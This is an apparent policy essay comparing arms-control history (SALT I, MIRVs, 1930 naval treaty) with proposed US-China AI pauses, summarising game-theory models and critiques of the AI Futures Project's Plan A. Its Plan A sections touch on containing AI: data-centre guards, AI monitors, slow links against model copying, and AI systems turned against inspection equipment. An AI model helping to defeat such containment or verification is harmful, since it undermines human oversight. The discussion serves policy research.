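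Both countries could also modernize their missiles, though Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that modernized launchers had to stay within set dimensions. No such rule covered warheads. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States had been deploying such missiles since 1970, and the Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973.

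By the late 1970s, the American missile force looked like this:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II and Titan II (land) | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| All | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

Each Polaris carried three warheads, but they all fell on one target. The number of launchers had not changed since the freeze began, but their missiles could hit more than four times as many targets as the same number of single-warhead missiles.

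### What the omission did for the agreement

Leaving out MIRVs probably made the agreement possible. In 1970, the United States had offered to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have left the Soviet Union without a technology that the Americans had already tested, and Moscow did not accept foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up while the Americans stopped. The two sides never bargained seriously over the difference.

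The omission also helped the American government defend the unequal launcher limits at home. The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers, but the United States had more warheads and expected to keep that lead for some years.

The agreement held for its five years, and both countries said they would go on observing it after it expired in 1977. Their compliance is weak evidence of the agreement's strength, because complying was easy when neither country had to give up the weapon it most wanted. The freeze did stop the Soviet Union from adding silos, which it had been doing quickly, but the freeze also moved the competition into warheads, much as the 1922 treaty had moved it into cruisers.

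A limit on compute could have the same effect on AI. Finke points out that capping training compute would not halt AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the systems. If those improvements were large enough, the parties could comply fully with the agreement and still race toward the threshold.

### What it did for the nuclear balance

MIRVs favored whichever side fired first. Suppose a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up 100 missiles to destroy 80 and ends up worse off relative to its opponent. With three warheads per missile, the same 100 missiles can destroy 240. Each side then has more reason to strike early in a crisis and to fear that the other will.

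In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missiles, the SS-18, with about ten warheads each. It needed only 211 of those missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos. American officials had worried about this since the 1970s, and it became an argument for new American missiles.

The danger was smaller than it appears from those figures. About 70 percent of American missile warheads were on submarines, beyond the reach of a Soviet strike on the silos, and bombers carried more weapons. After a Soviet first strike, the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. MIRVs made both sides' land-based missiles more vulnerable and more threatening, but both sides could still retaliate.

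The United States continued to deploy MIRVs even though their original justification had also largely disappeared by 1972. American planners had wanted many warheads so that some would get through Soviet missile defenses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed with the Interim Agreement, limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 launchers per site, according to *SALT Treaties*.

Some of the people involved later regretted how they had handled MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the talks as national security adviser, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970, though he did not know what he would have concluded. His aide William Hyland was blunter in his memoirs, calling the failure to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of the talks and saying it had harmed American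 security. The risk had been foreseeable. In April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment.

Limiting MIRVs became harder after the Soviet tests. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, but satellites can only count silos, not the warheads inside a missile. A test ban would have been easiest to verify before both countries had completed their tests. *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a draft of the next treaty held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, already needed a separate protocol on MIRV verification. The treaty that the two countries signed in 1979 allowed each of them 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads, when the United States had 1,046 and the Soviet Union had fewer.

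This history gives one important reason to prefer a fixed limit. The parties avoided a difficult restriction in 1972. By the time they were ready to negotiate one, both had the weapon, and the limit they could agree on was higher than either side's arsenal.

### The one advance with a timetable was one-sided

None of these agreements provided for a shared advance. The naval escalator clauses let the parties build more in response to building by outsiders, while Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel lowers its price because its own members are tempted to cheat. SALT I did not restrict MIRVs, so there was no limit to loosen, and each country deployed them when it was ready.

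The nearest thing to a planned advance was Article 18 of the 1930 treaty, which set a timetable for the last three of the eighteen heavy cruisers allowed to the United States. It could complete the sixteenth no earlier than 1936, the seventeenth no earlier than 1937 and the eighteenth no earlier than 1938. Japan's limit stayed at 108,400 tons. At 10,000 tons for each American ship, the timetable would have changed the balance as follows:

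| End of year | Most American tonnage allowed | Japan's limit as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 150,000 | 72% |
| 1936 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 1937 | 170,000 | 64% |
| 1938 | 180,000 | 60% |

Japan's navy had wanted at least 70 percent. The delay gave it that for a few years, which made the treaty easier to accept in 1930. But Japan could also foresee that its position would deteriorate from 1936 on if the limits stayed in force. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's cartel model, expecting such a decline weakens cooperation before the decline begins, and Japan gave notice about a year before the sixteenth cruiser's earliest completion date. The timetable was at most a small part of the reason, since Japan wanted full equality in every type of ship. Still, if a treaty's schedule lets one party add weapons while the other cannot, the second party can see in advance when it would need to leave.

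## Would a shared advance lower the gain from cheating? A model of a paused AI race

Loosening helps a cartel because it leaves a cheater less to gain, but it may not do the same for an AI agreement. A shared advance can reduce the gain from cheating by keeping either country from getting ahead and by giving both the benefits of better systems. But it also moves both closer to a capability that could decide the race and exposes them to more dangerous systems.

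No published paper seems to apply Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel result to AI limits by name, so applying it to AI is an inference. But several economic models of AI races appeared in 2026, and they help check the step this inference depends on.

### What moving together removes, and what it leaves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. He follows them from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and neither is an estimate.

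In this model, most of the speed comes from the wish to be first. If arriving early no longer improved a company's chance of winning the prize, the companies would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12 percent. Halving that advantage would lower the risk only to 49 percent. If every company published its findings immediately, so that all worked from a shared frontier, they would slow to the pace of a common rule, which takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added.

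This is the best case for a shared advance, but two countries that raise a limit together do not automatically share their results. Gan also warns that private research would bring the race back. An agreement between countries has to prevent such research, and a secret program could start from whatever the two had shared.

The danger depends on where the advance takes place. Gan assumes that three-quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range. His formulas imply this split at full speed:

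| Part of the capability range | Time needed | Share of the total danger |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 months | 9% |
| Second quarter | 4.1 months | 16% |
| Third quarter | 1.9 months | 27% |
| Last quarter | 1.0 month | 48% |

A shared advance through the first quarter is slow and relatively safe. An advance of the same size through the last quarter takes a month and is five times as dangerous, though safety research beforehand would reduce the danger.

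Ordinary penalties also deter a government less as it gets closer to a decisive capability. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive lead against other countries. A penalty that looks heavy today, such as a loss of reputation or money, may look trivial to a government about to gain overwhelming power. They call this the power shift problem, though they doubt that a decisive lead is possible.

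### When danger holds the parties together

The risk of disaster can also make a joint advance easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed pace. A disaster, which could end both companies' profits, is possible only if one company's capability exceeds what safety work can handle. The companies can advance together exactly as fast as safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing, and it is close to a continuous shared advance.

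If the risk is constant above the safe level, permanent pacing can be self-enforcing only if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which disaster strikes, $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development, $\alpha$ is how fast a company's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies would get by racing.

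For instance, suppose full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety improves half as fast as capability could. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to each company's profit growth. If racing carries a disaster risk below 5 percent a year, the companies cannot sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, they may either pace or race. Above 10 percent, it is no longer an equilibrium for each company to race regardless of what the other does.

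Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the threat of a race could not hold governments to a joint pace when they consider a race fairly safe.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the rival reacts soon enough.

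A shared advance also has to stop somewhere, and *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows why stopping may be difficult. In the model, each rival would stop if the other did. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may go on forever, because neither expects the other to respond in time. Faster monitoring helps, but it also tempts each rival to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Two countries that loosen a limit would therefore do well to agree on the new one before they start advancing.

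### Gan's model of a pause

A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), comes closest to measuring the gain from a breakout under an AI agreement. It is a single-author working paper, and Gan chose most of its inputs for illustration. In the model, one country is six months ahead of another, and both agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either can break the agreement by secretly advancing.

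A country's payoff from each outcome is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it then has, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, they split control equally.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
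| It breaks out successfully | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a country that detects a breakout in time can restart its own program, which turns the breakout into a race. It does better by restarting because it gets 1.0 in a race and only 0.6 if it waits.

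Suppose monitoring would expose a secret program at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and the other country has a response window of $w$ months. The breakout stays hidden throughout the window with probability $e^{-mw}$. The country considering it compares a steady 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, and it complies if

$$e^{-mw}(3.2-1.0) \le 2.5-1.0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

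A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and a country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept more monitoring than $m = 1.5/27$, or about 0.056. The agreement works only if the monitoring needed is within this limit, which requires a window of at least $0.383/0.0556 = 6.89$ months. Gan calls this the critical window.

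At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and $m$ has to be only 0.032. Monitoring would then take 31 months on average to expose a breakout, and a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cheating still wouldn't be worthwhile, because a successful cheater gains only 0.7 over cooperating and an exposed one loses 1.5.

This might not reassure a government. If it insisted that a breakout have at most a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Gan's condition deters a government that calculates cautiously, but it offers little protection against one that miscalculates or values control more than he assumes.

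### Why a fixed limit weakens while it stands still

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap with its own research.

But during the pause, both countries keep adding compute. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the compute used to train machine learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and his model of the pause assumes the same rate for installed compute. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks out late in the pause starts from the same capability as one that breaks out early but can do research much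 faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Agreement holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window after month 18.9. From then on, each country would lose more by deterring a breakout than it gains from the agreement, so both would rather race, even though neither has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

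In the cartel, a boom raises the profit from cheating. Here the prize for a successful breakout stays at 3.2, but the other country has less time to stop it. A fixed AI limit could therefore weaken well before either country comes near a capability threshold, because both have kept buying chips.

The date is much less certain than the mechanism. The agreement would hold only until month 10.9 if either restarting took two months after a breakout was exposed or compute doubled every three months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never form.

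Gan also considers the case where governments expect the much greater danger in his scenario, an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if they race from the start. At first, the leader would rather wait than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to do so is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. This complicates the lesson from Fudenberg and Koh, because greater danger makes cooperation more valuable but can also make punishment too dangerous to carry out.

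Another weak point is Gan's assumption that a follower wins the prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. Even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited all 36 months before restarting, the leader would still reach the top capability level first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if the follower's temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

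### Rivals of nearly equal strength

Gan's main example leaves the follower heavily dependent on the leader. The more alike the two countries are, the sooner the agreement fails:

| Rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader, instead of 81% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 4.4 | never |
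| Equal countries, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal countries, 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |

If two equal countries pause, either one can get ahead as soon as it cheats. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would settle the contest, measuring the lead in months of full-speed progress from the level of the pause.

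A shared advance that lets the follower catch up could therefore shorten the agreement, because it turns a leader and a follower into equals. Giving the follower a larger share of the rewards has the opposite effect. In the main example, the agreement holds until month 25.7 if the follower expects 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, but only until month 10.8 if it expects 45 percent. This is because the follower is the more dangerous cheater in this example, and a larger share gives it more to lose.

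Giving the weaker country a larger share of what AI produces may therefore be a better concession than giving it more capable systems.

### Making the pause worth more

An agreement can last longer without any advance in capability. In one version of Gan's model, the two countries commit to the same safety research and verify that both carry it out. His simulation suggests this would cut the risk left after a full 36-month pause by about a third, because the follower's safety research is otherwise less productive.

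In the game, the chance of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Cooperation then has a payoff of 2.6, and the critical window shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months, so the agreement holds until month 25.5. It would hold longer than in the main example if verifying the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 percent.

Cheaper monitoring would help even more. If it cost half as much, the original agreement would hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips to verify how they are used. They calculate that closely testing one random device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But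 inspectors would also have to look for secret stockpiles of ordinary chips, so the total cost is hard to predict.

### A joint restart before the window closes

The most natural use of loosening in this model is to end the pause before monitoring becomes too expensive. Gan mentions an earlier scheduled restart as an option but does not work out a date, though one can be calculated from his numbers.

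Affordable monitoring deters a breakout until month 18.9. A follower that breaks out in that month catches up 6.89 months later, in month 25.8. Later breakouts finish later, so one launched in month 24 would succeed in month 29.7. If both countries restart together at about month 25.8, no breakout launched after monitoring becomes too expensive can overtake the leader before the restart.

A scheduled restart gives a cheater less time to win the prize, but it doesn't shrink the prize as a cartel's price cut does. Cheating could also still bring some benefit, because a follower that secretly began in month 20 would be close behind the leader by month 25.8. Being close behind has no value in Gan's payoffs.

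The larger problem is what the countries expect after the restart. Gan's game covers only one round of decisions and does not price the period that follows. But his separate simulations suggest what stopping the pause early might cost:

| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |

These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top capability level ends the danger from the other. If it does not, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

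Interpolating between the rows gives a risk of about 6 percent for a restart at month 25.8, which is 3 to 4 percentage points more than for a full pause. Adding the difference to the 10 percent risk in Gan's game lowers the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.4. This small drop raises the critical window to almost 9 months, and monitoring becomes too expensive around month 11. The restart would then have to come earlier, at about month 20, which raises the risk further.

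Such corrections settled at a workable level in the earlier cartel example, but not here. The next correction pushes the payoff from cooperating below about 2.26, where no monitoring that the countries would pay for can deter a breakout even on the first day.

This calculation combines simulated risks with a risk Gan assumed, so it shows only how sensitive the result is. Still, it suggests that a scheduled return to full-speed racing would be a poor way to save a pause. The countries would have to keep cooperating after the restart, with inspections and a pace of development that preserve most of the pause's value. Otherwise the last-period problem also returns.

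### A smaller prize against a shorter distance

A managed advance might help more directly if it reduced the gain from a successful breakout. Suppose both countries already had strong defensive systems, and a successful cheater gained 91 percent of strategic control instead of all of it. In Gan's formula, the breakout payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.9, and the critical window would drop from 6.89 months to about 4.3.

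But if the same advance exposes both countries to more danger, they may lose the benefit. These figures are not Gan's and come from changing the inputs to his main example:

| Effect of the shared advance | Critical window (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Breakout payoff falls to 2.9 | 4.3 | about 31 |
| Risk under cooperation rises from 10% to 15% | 9.8 | about 8 |
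| Both | 6.8 | about 19 |

An extra 5 percentage points of risk cancels almost all of the gain from the smaller prize. An extra 8 points on their own would prevent the agreement.

The danger has this effect because it makes only cooperation riskier. If the shared advance added 5 points of risk to every outcome, including a race and a breakout, both countries would be worse off, but the agreement would last until about month 22, longer than with no advance. A breakout puts the most value at stake, so a danger common to every outcome would reduce its payoff most and would not make either country more tempted to cheat.

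The shorter distance to a decisive capability is easiest to see between equals. With research capacity doubling every year, Gan's formula for the last month in which the agreement holds can be written as

$$d^* = \frac{12}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{2^{\Delta/12}-1}{2^{w^*/12}-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the decisive lead in months and $w^*$ is the critical window. Suppose a 12-month lead is decisive, and the countries advance together at full speed for three months before pausing again. If the decisive capability itself has not moved, a cheater now needs only nine months of progress to reach it. The new pause holds for 5.7 months, so the agreement ends 8.7 months after it began. Had the countries stayed where they were, it would have lasted 12.4 months.

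A smaller prize can make up for this:

| Decisive lead | Last month of the pause, breakout payoff 3.2 | Last month of the pause, breakout payoff 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 15.5 |
| 6 months | never | 6.9 |

For the new pause to last as long as the original one, the three-month advance would have to lower the breakout payoff by about 7 percent, to just under 3.0. That reduction is small, but there is no evidence that an advance would produce it. More capable systems could lower the payoff by improving defenses and making a lead less useful, or raise it by giving both countries the tools for a faster sprint.

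Countries might be able to lower the breakout payoff without advancing at all. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to use a decisive lead to threaten another's survival. Some depend on technology that does not exist yet. But in Gan's model, a guarantee that left a successful cheater with 91 percent of strategic control would lower the breakout payoff as much as the shared advance, without bringing either country closer to the threshold.

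## Plan A: two countries raise the ceiling together

The most detailed proposal for a shared advance would bring the United States and China close to the threshold together and then hold them there for years. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 with more than a dozen supplements. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean. They call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one.

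None of the authors expects Plan A to happen. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. His objection is fair for the American side, since the authors assume a wise government in Washington. But they tried to have other countries act in their own interest, including by cheating, so the scenario is a better test of whether a deal could hold than of whether anyone would sign it.

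### How the ceiling moves

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a named author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Then they track down the existing chips. Most sit in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. By the scenario's estimate, this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. These chips go to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each country's inspectors can check what the other is training. The monitoring equipment isn't ready yet, though Alexander thinks it would take only a year or two.

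From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train more capable systems in these data centers, up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world can use the resulting systems. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, because guards and monitoring can still contain such systems. The connections out of a data center are so slow that copying a model would take decades, and AI systems from other companies watch for suspicious behavior. Alexander doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence.

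The pause lasts until about 2040, while billions of AI systems research alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. If they succeed, the governments give aligned systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and development toward superintelligence resumes. The date was chosen partly for the story's convenience, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the systems judged it necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that this stage would work. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes him as expecting people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. Soares thinks the plan's best hope is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

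Most of the advance comes from more chips. The two governments hold back better algorithms, which could leak to a secret project. Companies may study new methods but have to publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. Publication is supposed to make research races less rewarding and let outsiders check the regulators' work. It probably can't slow progress much on its own. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Dean had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

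The ceiling therefore depends on a long series of decisions about particular methods, and the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about them. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that covers both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that international agreements are supposed to narrow this kind of bargaining. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. But the presidents would be renegotiating under pressure, and in the two-country example, talks with an even chance of failure broke the agreement a year early.

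The same critique objects that the inspections would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, since the scenario reserves only the equivalent of 100,000 high-end chips worldwide for consumer services that are certain to keep no records. The scenario's authors reply that governments can already look into data centers when they want to, and that the plan would still work with much more private use.

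### Reasons for not going too slowly

Alexander argues against leaving the ceiling where it was, mainly because agreements decay. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades between them, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years, so he thinks the parties should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. According to Friedman, the authors see about a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 6 percent a year, well below the one-in-six yearly risk that the limit in the two-country example could survive. Decay at this rate wouldn't by itself make the parties cheat, but it limits how long they can rely on the agreement.

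The two countries face another deadline because of hidden chips. Alexander supposes that China has hidden 1.5 percent of its compute and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly designing better successors) and gain a decisive advantage. They are not very sure of this, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

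Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to look for machines that almost anyone could hide, so no country could verify the agreement. Alexander adds, in a point the main text leaves out, that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that those risks accumulate while the world waits.

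The cartel loosens for a different reason. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms lower their price because a boom makes cheating more profitable that year, and a lower price leaves a cheater less to win. Alexander's reasons depend on elapsed time, since the deal would decay and the hidden chips would keep running even if the temptation to cheat never changed. Raising the ceiling doesn't lower the yearly chance of collapse and only gets more out of the years available. The cartel also loosens most when the temptation to cheat peaks, whereas Plan A loosens on the way to top-expert AI and then returns to a fixed limit there, where a secret sprint to superintelligence would presumably gain a cheater the most.

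Two parts of the plan do affect the incentive constraint. One is the wealth it is meant to create. Mowshowitz says the plan stops short of a full shutdown partly because people need some dividend from an agreement if it is to last. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the slowdown comes with an economy that roughly doubles every year. Alexander reports that payments to each American would rise from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Those figures are hard to believe, but even a much smaller boom would raise the value of continued cooperation.

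The other is that a higher common ceiling gives a secret project a smaller lead. In the discussion of the announcement, someone from the AI Futures Project argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one if everybody else had shut down. This is the same mechanism as in the cartel, although it came up only in a reply about secret projects. Another commenter pointed out that fear of AI can't replace this mechanism, because governments that consider AI more dangerous will agree on a lower ceiling, and each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it.

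### If the deal breaks down, the race is faster

The declared chips would also be dangerous if the deal broke down, as Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates while putting up huge buildings of dry tinder.

The deal stops software progress from about 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but the stock of chips keeps growing. It grows about fivefold a year at first, and between 1.3 and 2 times a year from 2034 on. By the start of 2033 there is roughly 100 times as much compute as when software progress stopped, and by 2040 roughly 10,000 times as much. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be about 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040, which Davidson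 rounds to 600.

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion | Time for a year's progress | The same, if a tenth of the work can't go faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours | 37 days |

The last column accounts for a point made by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that some steps take time however many chips a project has. More compute won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. The tenth is invented, but such a bottleneck affects the 2040 figure far more than the 2033 one. The growth rates also leave a wide range for 2040, from about 240 to 1,600 times as fast. Still, 37 days is less than half the time the naval powers of 1936 gave themselves just to consult.

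The same estimate helps explain why the authors worry less about hidden chips. A project with 1.5 percent of the compute would be about 19 times slower, which fits their figure of more than a decade. A secret project also has less to steal if the visible advance comes from chips instead of algorithms.

The methods that the consortium bans add to the danger that declared chips pose in a breakdown, because they remain public and a cheater could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries also become able to start an intelligence explosion through the 2030s. Davidson concludes that the pause becomes less stable, because one secret project could have superintelligence within a week, and a government that fears this has a reason to go first. If the deal fails, the race that follows is more dangerous than it would have been without a deal.

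In the incentive constraint, the gain from cheating keeps growing after the ceiling stops rising. In Gan's model, which has a related weakness, research speed doubles each year, while the figures here imply that it more than triples each year until 2034. The deal is also more likely to fail late than early. If the estimated 48 percent risk of failure is spread evenly over the ten years from 2030, the deal has an 18 percent chance of failing before 2033 and a further 30 percent chance of failing between 2033 and 2040.

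How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If extinction was 99 percent likely anyway, Davidson thinks a faster explosion adds little harm. But if the risk was 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Destroying each other's data centers

Plan A's main answer to this problem, which Davidson raised when he commented on a draft, is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips run only while they receive encrypted messages from China. China puts its data centers in Canada and depends on American messages in the same way. A country that detects a breach destroys the other's data centers and stops the messages, and the other can do the same in return. Each country also keeps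 its chip factories and robots in special zones that its rival can easily destroy, because a cheater could otherwise use them to rebuild.

Davidson doubts that a country would detect a breach quickly enough. If detection takes several days, the explosion may be over, or the cheater may have copied out its models and algorithms and be ready to start the next race with a lead. A cheater could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the inspection equipment. He suggests that developers everywhere build their systems to refuse such work. A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson lists.

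Even if one country promptly detected the other's cheating, it might take too long to destroy the data centers. The cheater could disrupt its rival's forces or fly in troops to defend the sites, or it might already have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Davidson's partial remedy is to keep each country's military away from the region where its own data centers are. A third power would complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breach.

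Davidson worries most that the injured country might choose not to strike. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The same fear would work against Plan A, because a country that destroys a cheater's data centers can expect to lose its own. If the United States cheated, China could strike and accept enormous, certain losses, or it could keep its data centers and race. Striking wouldn't help it win the race either. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps some chips in storage that the other cannot threaten, and the United States has 80 percent of these while China has 8 percent. If both countries lost their data centers, China would therefore go from about half of American compute to a tenth.

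An invented example shows how much a government would have to fear catastrophe before it would strike. Suppose it values its future at 40 if both sides lose their data centers, 60 if it races from behind and avoids catastrophe, and 0 if catastrophe comes. It strikes only if it thinks the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is above one in three. If the destruction also takes the factories and robots, and leaves it with a future worth 10, the chance has to be above five in six.

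In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating was to restart the race, so governments that greatly feared the race could not credibly threaten it. Plan A improves on this because its punishment is meant to stop a race, so greater fear of one makes the threat more credible. But growth under the plan makes this threat less credible, since each year adds to what both sides would destroy if the threat were carried out.

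Deterrence doesn't require certainty, and a government that sees a 50% chance of losing most of its economy may well comply. Davidson would reply that presidents change, public support fades, and a few days of hesitation could be fatal. He also notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

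His possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers, without a human decision, when they detect a violation. This would contradict the agreement on human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen. It also requires violations to be unmistakable. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an advance in AI is dangerous. It also warns that a government might start the destruction for unrelated reasons. China might do so if its economy depended less on chips than the American one. Davidson expects mutual destruction to reduce China's relative strength in AI, but China could still gain in other ways.

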